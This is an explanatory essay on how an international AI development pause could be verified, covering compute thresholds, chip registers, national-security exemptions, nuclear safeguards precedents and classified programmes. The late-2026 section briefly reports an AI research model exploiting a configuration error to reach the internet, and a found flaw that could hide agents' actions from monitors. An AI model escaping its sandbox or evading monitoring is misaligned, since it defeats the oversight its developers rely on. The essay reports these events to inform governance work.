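# How verification of an AI development pause handles exempted and secret activity

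## What would a pause forbid, and how would anyone check it?

A pause on AI development is a rule that temporarily stops AI training or research above a stated limit but permits other uses of AI. In training, thousands of specialised chips process very large amounts of data for weeks or months and adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model is called inference, and a pause would normally allow it. People who want a pause fear that developers will build systems nobody can control before anyone learns to make them safe. No binding international pause was in force as of October 2026, so a draft is the best guide to what one would involve.

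Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping the rules. A pause needs a lot of it because the parties would be rivals. A government that stopped while its competitor continued in secret would fall behind, and each side would suspect the other of cheating.

### The limits in MIRI's draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a pause, with commentary on its articles, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that thinks superintelligence would most likely kill everyone if anyone built it under present conditions. They define superintelligence as an AI so far above human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Readers who doubt MIRI's view can still use the draft, since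 most of its provisions would also serve a pause adopted for another reason. The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, each with a veto. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and update the technical definitions.

The draft limits training runs by their total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they use. It bans any run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must report the run before it starts and give inspectors access to the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing while physically present at the site. The run may use only methods on an approved list, and the Technical Body can ask for copies of the partly trained model or order the run to stop. Runs below 10^22 need no permission. A separate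 ban, at 10^23 FLOP, covers further training of models that existed before the agreement. Developers have already published many of those models, and published models cannot be recalled.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times what the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit there to leave a margin for better algorithms, and they describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

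The draft ties its limits to chips because an outsider can count them but cannot directly observe a FLOP total. It measures them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power, whether the chips share a building or work together over fast links, may exist only in a facility that its government has declared and that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Governments would have 120 days to find all larger groups, move them into declared facilities and submit a register, which they would then update at least every 90 days. Smaller groups could stay where they are, provided nobody links them into a group above the limit.

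Why 16? The answer comes from a rule of thumb that does a lot of work in this subject:

FLOP = chips × useful speed × time

A chip's useful speed is lower than its rated speed because chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for memory and for each other. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a reasonable assumption for its useful speed is about 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. Sixteen chips then deliver 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP a second, which takes them past the 10^22 threshold in about 18 days but to 10^24 only after about five years. Someone with an unmonitored rack could therefore enter the band that requires approval, but reaching the banned zone would take impractically long.

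Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times for the same hardware, with 7.3 days to reach 10^22 and two years to reach 10^24. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast on an H100, and that the chips achieve 50% of their rated speed. Both sets of assumptions are defensible, and how much the 16-chip rule protects depends on which set is closer to what a determined violator could achieve.

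A larger problem with counting operations is that the same number can produce a more capable model each year. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on computing power will not by itself pause AI development, because better data and algorithms keep improving models beneath the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued for three years, a run of about 4 × 10^22 FLOP would match what takes 10^24 today, and the 16 unmonitored chips could finish it in a little over two months. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training methods, better AI chips, and ways of spreading a training run across scattered sites. Research is much harder to count than chips are. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, protecting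 whistleblowers and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. They are somewhat reassured that few people have the necessary skills, by their estimate thousands or tens of thousands.

The draft leaves the length of the pause open, but the pause is meant to last decades if safety research needs that long. Finke studied how earlier weapons and environmental treaties end and found that none named the conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. They mostly cover withdrawal by a single state. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing the limits. He also recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Withdrawal is a different problem from cheating because the state announces it, though a state that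 had already hidden chips would start from a better position on the day it left.

### Checking what is declared, and looking for what isn't

Declared activity means the chips, sites or work that a party has reported to the verifier, whether or not anyone inspects them. A verifier has to establish both that declared activity is as the party describes it and that nothing relevant has gone undeclared. These two jobs require different tools, and success at one is little evidence of success at the other.

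Engineers have made more progress on checking declared chips. MIRI's *Summary* of a longer paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describes several methods. A data centre can log what its chips do, and a verifier can rerun a sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust to see whether the results match. A verifier can also measure electricity use and network traffic from outside the machines. Large training runs need very fast connections between chips, so a limit on connection speed would hinder training while leaving much inference possible. The draft agreement allows all of these methods, along with resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. If the Technical Body decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance about some chips, the owner must switch those chips off.

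Much of this is still at the pilot stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, reports on a trial system for rerunning work on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo builds such equipment, so its optimism about the field is to be expected, but it gives useful examples of claims that a verifier might one day test: that certain chips are doing only inference, that the model running on them has passed agreed tests, or that a training run is following agreed code and data. All of these claims concern chips whose location the verifier already knows. Even a perfect instrument on every declared rack would not detect an undeclared one, which is presumably part of why Amodo wants the technical tools combined with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

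Inspectors searching for undeclared activity have no list of sites to start from, and their chance of finding a site depends heavily on its size. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They say it is a significant challenge for their own scheme to establish confidence that a party has no secret project on undeclared chips. MIRI observes that close monitoring of large data centres gives a would-be cheat a reason to spread the work over many small ones, so better checks on declared sites make undeclared activity harder to find.

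### Coverage, and an invented country

Coverage is the share of relevant activity, usually measured in computing power, that the verifier can observe well enough to notice a violation. Suppose records of chip production, sales and imports imply that a country holds 2,000,000 H100-equivalents.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Share | What the verifier knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 1,700,000 | 85% | Where they are and, within limits, what they are doing |
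| Declared but exempt from inspection | 200,000 | 10% | What the government has reported about them |
| Unaccounted for | 100,000 | 5% | Only that supply records imply they exist |

Estimated coverage is 85%. The government could truthfully announce that it has declared 95% of its chips, but this would make coverage sound better than it is, because the verifier cannot see what any of the 200,000 exempt chips are doing. Even the 85% estimate is optimistic, since it assumes that a violation would show on every monitored chip. It also assumes that the total of 2,000,000 is correct, although supply records contain errors. The 100,000 missing chips do not prove cheating, since some may have broken, left the country or never arrived.

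A percentage also hides the most important quantity, the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from this number and not only from the chips' share of the total, and the FLOP rule supports their argument. If the 100,000 unaccounted-for chips formed a single cluster, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. In a country with only 2,000 chips and the same shares, coverage would still be 85%, but the missing 5% would be 100 chips, which would need more than nine months.

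### Four kinds of activity that a verifier sees badly

Exempted activity is work that the agreement or law places outside some or all of its limits or inspections. Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body may authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe. A carve-out can even permit a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP. Facilities that are sensitive for national security may receive lighter inspection, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners, but the authors still want to verify that military and intelligence data centres are not doing dangerous AI work. The invented country's exemption goes further, since its 200,000 exempt chips are not inspected at all.

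A classified programme is government work whose content, and sometimes existence, the law restricts to cleared people. This secrecy makes verification harder, but it may have nothing to do with breaking the rules. A navy has reasons to keep foreigners away from its submarine designs whether or not it is training a forbidden model on the same computers.

Emergency activity is work that a government does under powers that let it set aside ordinary rules in a crisis. Even the MIRI draft makes a small exception for emergencies. It normally requires 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval before any AI chips move, but a party making an emergency transfer for safety or security reasons may report it as soon as practicable, with verification to follow.

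A covert project is prohibited AI development that a party or other actor hides from the verifier. Of the four kinds, only this one is a violation by definition.

Exempt and secret activity can overlap, but neither implies the other. A state can declare a classified site and admit inspectors under agreed restrictions, and a hospital network could openly run medical models under an exemption. A declaration of emergency could move chips out of the monitored row of the table overnight, reducing coverage even though no chips had gone missing. The most awkward combination is a covert project inside an exempt facility, where the chips are declared and the exemption is lawful but the forbidden work is hidden. In the invented country, the 100,000 missing chips may be idle while a prohibited run proceeds among the 200,000 known ones, so it would be a mistake to look for violations only among the missing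 chips.

### Where things stood in late 2026

The pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 were self-imposed. In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed training by trial and reward, and internal use of those models, after 11 days. The company chose what to stop and what repairs would be enough to start again. It restarted training on October 1 and announced this on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders had only a partial view. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found weaknesses in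 OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of actions by AI agents from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Leading figures from all the major AI developers have asked for more than this. In a July 28 letter known as "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Amodo, they requested the means to slow down but stopped short of agreeing to do so.

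So far, governments have only reached the stage of talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that after a September summit in Washington, the two countries agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November. China's foreign ministry described a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

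An incident channel transmits what each government decides to send. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, who said that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on when to notify each other. Neither step would give anyone a right to inspect.

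When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed, by Bessent's account, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Trump said on the same trip that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. None of this reporting, which runs to late November 2026, describes a shared limit on training or a text on verification.

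## What happens when national security work is exempt?

The invented country's 200,000 exempt chips could reach the 10^24 limit in about three and a half hours, or about 1.4 hours under Scher and colleagues' assumptions. Both figures assume the chips work as a single cluster, which is the best case for a violator. Splitting them evenly across ten sites would not help the verifier much, since one site with 20,000 chips could still finish in a day and a half.

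Unless something else constrains the exempt chips, the whole limit depends on trusting the government. How bad this is depends on how negotiators word the national security exemption. They could write it in at least four ways, which leave a verifier with very different amounts of information.

| Design | Does the training limit still apply? | What the verifier still knows |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude a purpose, such as defence | No | Nothing about the excluded work, and perhaps not even how many chips it uses |
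| Exclude a site | Not in any way that an outsider can check | Where the site is, and what shows from outside, such as power lines, heat and deliveries |
| Exempt work from the limit but not from reporting | No | How many chips the work uses and how large its training runs are, if the reports are honest |
| Exempt work from inspection but not from the limit | Yes | How many chips the party has declared and where they are, but not what they compute |

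Excluding a purpose is the widest design because the exclusion applies to a type of work, wherever it is done. A government can bring any data centre under the exclusion by changing what the data centre does or how it describes that work. Excluding a site is narrower because the site has a physical boundary that chips have to cross.

Suppose a military trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit. If the military is exempt from the limit but not from reporting, the run is lawful and the rival government hears about it. If it is exempt only from inspection, the run violates the limit, but the rival may never find out. A government that mainly fears being overtaken might prefer the first exemption, because it would know about the run.

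### Two European texts that exclude defence

Existing AI laws show what governments ask for when they negotiate about AI and security, though these laws were not written to support a pause. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI that companies and public bodies sell or use in the EU. Article 2(3) leaves national security to the member states and exempts any AI system sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The Act's preamble makes clear that a system with both military and civilian uses must still follow the rules.

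The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in the same year. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention. A party also need not apply the convention to other activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it still respects international law and its own democratic institutions. Article 3 does not require any outside body to agree, so in practice the national security exception is close to self-judging, meaning that only the party invoking it decides whether it is justified.

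Neither clause obliges a government to report how much work it has excluded. That is tolerable in laws about product safety and human rights, which do not depend on a count of every chip, but in a pause it would leave the verifier with no figure for the chips used in excluded work. Copying a further exclusion in the Council of Europe text would be worse, because it leaves out most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, which is the stage a pause tries to stop.

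### Why purpose is hard to check

A purpose test depends on what the work is for, which no one can tell from the chip. The same H100 can translate intercepted messages in the morning and run a shopping assistant in the afternoon.

A civilian AI model and a military one can look the same, and a trained model has no emissions like those that arms inspectors have used to distinguish similar weapons. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which had identical first stages. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by their neutron emissions.

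Partnerships between defence contractors and technology companies add to the difficulty. According to the same article, Anduril works with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta. A company in such a partnership could train one general-purpose model and supply it to a ministry, a bank and the public. A pause has to be enforced before or during the training run, when the only evidence of whether the run is military work is the company's account of what it plans to do afterwards.

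A rule that exempts only "exclusively" military systems is narrower, but checking whether a system qualifies requires the information that the exemption protects. To confirm that a model has no civilian use, an inspector would have to see who uses it and for what.

Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by making purpose irrelevant. Under their draft, anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated aim. This is harsh on a developer with an innocent project, but it means inspectors have to determine how large the run was, which they have some hope of doing.

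### What paragraph 14 makes a state reveal

Nuclear law has contained a military exemption for more than fifty years. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires states without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. These checks, called safeguards, combine accounting, surveillance and inspection. The treaty forbids these states to make nuclear explosives, but not to use nuclear material for a non-explosive military purpose such as powering a submarine. Safeguards agreements follow a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153, and paragraph 14 of that text covers the submarine case.

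A state that wants to use safeguarded material in this way must tell the IAEA about the activity and make clear that the use breaks no earlier promise to keep the material peaceful, and that nobody will make explosives from it while safeguards are off. The state and the IAEA then make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of its unsafeguarded material and of any exports. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

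The state can keep nearly everything else about the military activity secret. The IAEA must give its agreement as promptly as possible, and the agreement covers only timing, procedures, reporting and similar matters. In giving it, the IAEA does not approve the military activity or gain classified knowledge of it. Paragraph 14 does not require the state to report where the material is.

In the table's terms, this exempts material from inspection but not from the limit, because the ban on explosives still applies. Under a similar rule for chips, a government would report the number and type of its exempt chips, promise not to train a forbidden model on them, and return them to monitoring when the secret work ended. The invented country's arrangement is similar.

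The IAEA's weak position was deliberate. Mayhew (2023), in *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*, traced it through documents from Committee 22, which negotiated the model text. The IAEA's Director General had proposed that the Board of Governors, on which member states sit, should approve each arrangement. Committee members objected that the treaty permitted these uses, so arrangements should be quick and no state should be able to block one because it disliked the use. The Director General may consult the Board but is not required to.

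### Submarines in Australia, Brazil and South Korea

No state had completed an arrangement under paragraph 14 as of November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*, so nobody knows how well the paragraph works. Three states are trying to reach one. Australia is acquiring submarines with British and American help under a 2021 pact called AUKUS. Brazil has its own programme, PROSUB. South Korea told the IAEA in September 2026 that it wanted to begin talks, and it hopes to launch its first boat in the mid-2030s.

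A submarine's fuel is technically hard to verify because the vessel carries it out of the inspectors' reach for long periods. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said in June that his experts had to find ways to ensure that the uranium leaving harbour matches what comes back (The Korea Herald, *S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine program poses no proliferation concerns*). He expected this to take a long time and said the answer would depend on the design of the submarine, its fuel and its base.

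In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Rauf (2025), a former IAEA official, is more critical and calls paragraph 14 a loophole. He says the IAEA loses its continuous record of the material once safeguards stop, which gives a state an opportunity to divert it. He also points out that the paragraph would cover submarines fuelled with weapon-grade uranium. South Korea plans to use uranium enriched to no more than 20%, while weapons typically need more than 90%, so two states could invoke the same clause and present very different risks. Mayhew therefore expects arrangements to vary with the enrichment level, the state's access to the fuel and the length of time without safeguards. The first arrangement will also set a precedent for the rest.

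So far the more prominent dispute has been over who decides on monitoring arrangements. At the Board meeting of November 18, China's ambassador, Li Song, said that the Board and all member states should decide how the IAEA monitors South Korea's fuel. A US State Department spokesperson replied that the IAEA already had the authority to negotiate such arrangements, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. China has made the same argument about Australia. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), Britain called China's agenda item politically motivated and insisted that member states have a right to deal with the IAEA in confidence. It also promised that Australia's arrangement would come to the Board "for appropriate action", which leaves open whether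 the Board could refuse it.

A lack of public information has worsened the dispute over what the exemption means. The IAEA Director General's 2022 report on AUKUS went to member states but not to the public. Rauf (2022) found it thin, five pages mostly on procedure, and complained that the IAEA still had not released the records of Committee 22, whose discussions had produced the exemption half a century earlier. Mayhew was able to use some of those records in 2023.

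The two governments in this dispute are the ones that would have to run a pause. If an AI agreement did not clearly specify how exemptions are approved, they would probably have the same dispute again, with higher stakes because both would be claiming exemptions for themselves.

Under Paragraph 14, a state withdraws nuclear material that was already subject to safeguards, so the IAEA should know how much was withdrawn. A verifier of chips would have no such starting figure if a government could exempt them before anyone had counted them.

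### Military AI in the MIRI draft and the Oxford report

None of the MIRI draft's fifteen articles exempts military or national security work. Its list of possible carve-outs omits defence, although the Technical Body's Director-General could add to it. Either the United States or China could veto a carve-out that favoured the other. Military data centres would get lighter inspection but would remain under the training limit.

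The draft does not define how sensitive a facility must be to qualify for lighter inspection, cap the number of facilities or chips that may receive it, or set an expiry date for carve-outs. Scher and colleagues leave much detail to later annexes, so these gaps may be unfinished work, but negotiators would have to fill them. At least a country would not decide alone whether its facility counts as sensitive, since the Technical Body coordinates the inspection methods for each site.

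Harack, Trager and colleagues, an Oxford-led group, assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes and that future treaties may have to regulate even those uses in detail. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that governments could after five years of serious effort. They rate verification for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and only "limited" after the five years, because weapons move around and governments guard them closely.

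This difference suggests where to draw the line. A pause targets large training runs, which happen in data centres, so exempting the small computers inside drones and missiles would weaken it little. Nuclear law has a similar rule in paragraph 36 of INFCIRC/153, which exempts plutonium containing more than 80% plutonium-238, a very poor material for a bomb, regardless of its intended use. Exempting hardware because it can't carry out a large training run is much safer than exempting it because its owner has a good reason for secrecy. Harack and colleagues also recommend that states keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would reduce the number of places where secrecy and inspection conflict.

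### Should there be an exemption at all?

The best argument for an exemption is that powerful states may not join without one. According to Rauf, Italy and Germany were the main states that pressed for the NPT's safeguards to cover only peaceful activities, and they were later instrumental in getting paragraph 14 into the model agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of their data centres, and they offer lighter inspection partly to make their agreement more acceptable. If the United States or China refused to sign an agreement because it had no exemptions, the verifier could not inspect anything in that country.

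A government may also need AI for defence, for example to find weaknesses in its own networks before an attacker does. This need supports only a narrow exemption. The pause permits inference, so a military could keep running the models it already has, and it would need an exemption only to train a new model above 10^24 FLOP. Far more often, it needs to keep its data and plans from foreign inspectors, which is a reason to restrict what inspectors see but a weak reason to let the military train above the limit.

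The arithmetic at the start of this section counts against any exemption, and so does the way a rival would react to it. Even if the exempt chips really are running logistics software, the other government cannot tell, and three and a half hours is too short for it to discover a violation and respond. If it plans for the worst, it will want an exempt stock of its own, and each government will then have a reason to keep its stock because the other has one. An exemption also gives officials a reason to move work into it, since work labeled "national security" is not inspected.

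Scher and colleagues also worry that different inspection rules for different sites could damage the agreement they propose if parties saw them as unfair. Rauf similarly complains that exempting naval submarine fuel creates two tiers in a system that is supposed to treat states alike.

On balance, there are strong reasons to limit inspection of national security work, but only weak ones to exempt it from the pause's limits. Excluding work because of its purpose has the weakest justification and gives up the most, since the excluded work is then neither limited nor counted.

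### Would a cap help?

Besides the exemption in paragraph 14, INFCIRC/153 has one based on quantity. Under paragraph 37, the IAEA must exempt small amounts of material from safeguards when a state asks, provided that the national total never exceeds one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium. The total is weighted by enrichment, so uranium enriched to 20% counts at a fifth of its weight and uranium enriched to 5% at an eightieth, much as a weak chip counts for less than one H100-equivalent. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that eight kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb, so the cap keeps the exempt material well below that amount. Paragraph 38 adds that it must be possible to reapply safeguards to exempt material if it is processed or stored together with safeguarded material.

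A similar rule for chips would set a national total and end the exemption for any chips connected to a monitored cluster. The size of that total is the problem. The table below uses the invented country, with its 2,000,000 chips, and assumes that all the exempt chips work together.

| Exempt chips | Share of all chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time on the assumptions of Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
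| 200,000 | 10% | 3.5 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 20,000 | 1% | 35 hours | 14 hours |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 14 days | 6 days |
| 200 | 0.01% | 145 days | 58 days |
| 80 | 0.004% | 1 year | 5 months |

To keep a forbidden run from finishing within a year, a cap would have to limit the entire country to about 80 chips, or about 32 on the faster assumptions. A major military seems unlikely to accept either limit. The cap would also have to fall over time if research on efficient training continued despite the ban. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, it would fall from 80 chips to about three within three years.

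An agreement might be able to exempt more chips in total if they were split into small, separate groups, because training runs normally need fast connections between chips. But Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to train across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, and a cautious negotiator would do the same.

A looser cap is still worth having because it limits how bad a violation could be. In a year, 2,000 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 25 times the limit but a hundredth of what 200,000 chips could do.

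### Counting at the boundary

A cap on chips means little unless someone can check it, and inspectors can do some of this from outside the site. The INF Treaty let inspectors monitor former missile plants from the perimeter for 13 years. They could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. At an exempt data centre, inspectors could count chips in and out at the gate and measure electricity and network traffic where the lines cross the fence. Sales records would provide a second count, since Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programmes bought their chips through channels that left traces.

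Suppliers could insist on this. A senior official at South Korea's foreign ministry told reporters that the United States would not provide nuclear material if the talks with the IAEA went badly, so the arrangement is in effect a condition of getting fuel. Few companies make advanced chips, and a pause agreement could similarly require a boundary count before anyone shipped chips to an exempt site. This would put less pressure on a country that made its own chips.

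Help Net Security proposes a system that tracks how much computing power each country uses for military AI, as inspectors now track nuclear material. The comparison is only partly apt. A state that makes a bomb from submarine fuel has to take the uranium out of the reactor, so a careful count can reveal the violation. But a state could train a forbidden model without moving any chips, and the model would be a file, so counting the chips that enter and leave a site would not reveal it.

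Electricity readings are of limited use for detecting forbidden runs. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 200,000 of them running continuously use 140 megawatts. A run of three and a half hours would use 0.04% of the year's consumption, and a meter at the fence could not distinguish it from permitted work. The meter would be more useful at a site its owner had declared idle, or at a site so small that a forbidden run would keep it busy for months.

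Boundary counting therefore gives a verifier an upper limit on what an exempt site could be doing. Finding out what the site is actually doing requires human or automated inspection inside it under agreed restrictions, which the next section covers.

### Expiry dates and reciprocal quotas

An exemption could lapse after a fixed period unless the parties renewed it. Paragraph 14 is weaker, because it requires the arrangement to identify the exemption's period or circumstances only "to the extent possible" and sets no maximum. In a pause, an exemption might expire every 90 days, when a party updated its register of chips. The government would then have to justify the exemption again, and the cap could be lowered as algorithms improved.

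An expiry date would not prevent a violation, because ninety days is more than 600 times as long as one would take on the 200,000 chips. Returning the chips to monitoring would not show what they had done in the meantime. Inspectors can weigh and analyse returned uranium, but a returned chip may hold no record of the previous month's work, and a model trained during the exemption would still exist after it ended. The main benefit of an expiry date is political, because an exemption that nobody has to renew tends to become permanent. Crisis waivers raise further problems, which are covered in the discussion of emergencies.

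Reciprocal quotas would give each party the same allowance of exempt chips. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a partial precedent, let the United States and the Soviet Union keep two missile-defence complexes each, later reduced to one. Equal allowances address the complaint about unfairness. They also remove one motive for building up an exempt stock, because a party cannot respond to its rival's allowance by claiming a larger one.

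Negotiators would have to decide whether each party may exempt the same percentage of its chips or the same number. If each could exempt 1%, a country with 2,000,000 chips would have 20,000 beyond inspection and a country with 200,000 would have 2,000. The country with fewer chips would call that unequal. An equal number would seem fairer to it, but would exempt a larger share of its chips than of the other country's. If 30 countries could each exempt 2,000 chips, 60,000 would be exempt worldwide, and a verifier would have 30 secret programmes to worry about instead of two.

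Making the allowance equal also doesn't limit its size. If both sides may exempt 200,000 chips, each can reach the training limit in an afternoon and knows that the other can too. With a quota of 2,000 chips, counted at the gate by the other side's inspectors, reaching the limit would take about two weeks on the slower assumptions and six days on the faster ones. The MIRI draft gives a government 24 hours to admit inspectors once the Executive Council orders a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Two weeks would leave time for such a visit during the run, but only if somebody had noticed a reason to request one and neither Washington nor Beijing had vetoed it.

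## Can inspectors check a classified programme without learning its secrets?

By counting the chips that pass through the gate, a verifier can estimate how much computing a secret site could do, but someone has to see inside to learn what the site is being used for. Governments classify programmes to prevent that kind of access. Arms inspectors have faced this problem at chemical plants and nuclear sites for decades and have found partial solutions, though these are hard to apply in a data centre.

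### What classification hides, and from whom

In the United States, for example, officials may read secret material only if they have a security clearance and need the material for a particular job. The most sensitive work is divided into compartments, each with its own access list. A technician in a secret data centre might know how many chips it has but not what they compute, while the researchers training a model there might not know how many other teams share the building. Few people therefore know enough to recognise a violation, which leaves few potential whistleblowers.

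Outsiders can learn little more from budgets. The US government publishes one annual total for its National Intelligence Program, $76.5 billion in fiscal year 2024, and almost nothing about how it divides the money. Two thousand H100s would cost about $63 million at the 2025 price, less than 0.1 per cent of that total, so no outsider could find the purchase in the published figure.

Legislators see more than the public, but not everything. The US Defense Department reports to the defence committees of Congress on its special access programmes, which have the tightest restrictions. The Secretary of Defense may leave out information if including it would harm national security, but must then give it to the chair and the senior minority-party member of each committee (10 U.S.C. § 119). In court, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence, and a judge may dismiss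 a case that cannot continue without it. Foreign inspectors normally see nothing, because they have no clearance and may work for the government the secrets are being kept from.

A programme whose details are secret (the Pentagon calls this "acknowledged") is easier to check than one whose existence is secret ("unacknowledged"). When a government acknowledges a programme, the verifier has somebody to negotiate with and can ask for a chip count. When it doesn't, officials would have to reveal that the programme exists before they could discuss how to protect its details. They might prefer to leave the chips off the register, even if the work is lawful, and the verifier would then find a shortfall that looks just like cheating.

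An agreement can ease this difficulty by asking governments to declare their buildings and chips but not the programmes that use them. An army could register a data centre with 5,000 chips without revealing who uses it. The register in the MIRI draft could work this way, except where a data centre's location is itself secret.

### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

Two political scientists, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, asked in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why states keep paying for arms races that an agreement could end. They concluded that the main obstacle is monitoring. It has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that a rival gains a military advantage. The condition can be written as an inequality:

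least access that would expose cheating ≤ most access the host can safely allow

If one government needs more inspection than the other will accept, both keep arming even though they would prefer to stop. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this in the interwar great-power rivalry, the Cold War and the inspections of Iraq after 1991.

Daley (2026) applies the argument to AI in *Proving the Negative*, an article in the online journal War on the Rocks. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare in advance every training run above a certain size and let monitors check it. The monitors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the work. This information could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, which facilities support national security, and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

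Daley borrows Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos with fermenters. A silo is large, stays in one place and has one obvious use, so a rival can check it without learning much else the owner wants to keep secret. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and inspecting it may expose unrelated commercial secrets in the same plant. A large AI cluster is about as easy to find as a silo, but its use is as hard to determine as a fermenter's.

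He expects fear of spying and doubt about compliance to reinforce each other. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors receive, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country cite that doubt and demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis may not help, because the tools that find violations can also extract secrets from records that seemed harmless when the host handed them over.

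A similar dispute arose in the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The dispute ended that year with a treaty that left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

### Where the argument depends on its assumptions

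The inequality assumes that a state cannot learn enough without the host's help. This is true of what chips compute, which Harack and colleagues judge that outsiders cannot reliably observe in detail. It is less true of buildings. Satellites can see large data centres, so declaring their locations gives away little.

The objection that inspections would reveal secrets assumes that what inspectors learn would help a rival in a war or an AI race. A chip count at a commercial cloud company probably wouldn't help much, but the training code for a new model might, and so might evidence that all of an army's planning depends on one site. Negotiators who treat every disclosure as equally dangerous will conclude too quickly that no agreement is possible.

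Most importantly, the argument assumes that inspectors cannot see evidence of compliance without also seeing the secret. If engineers could separate the two, the host could safely allow more access. Daley calls this property filterability, meaning that the host should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Whether AI monitoring could achieve this against a hostile state is, in his view, conjecture.

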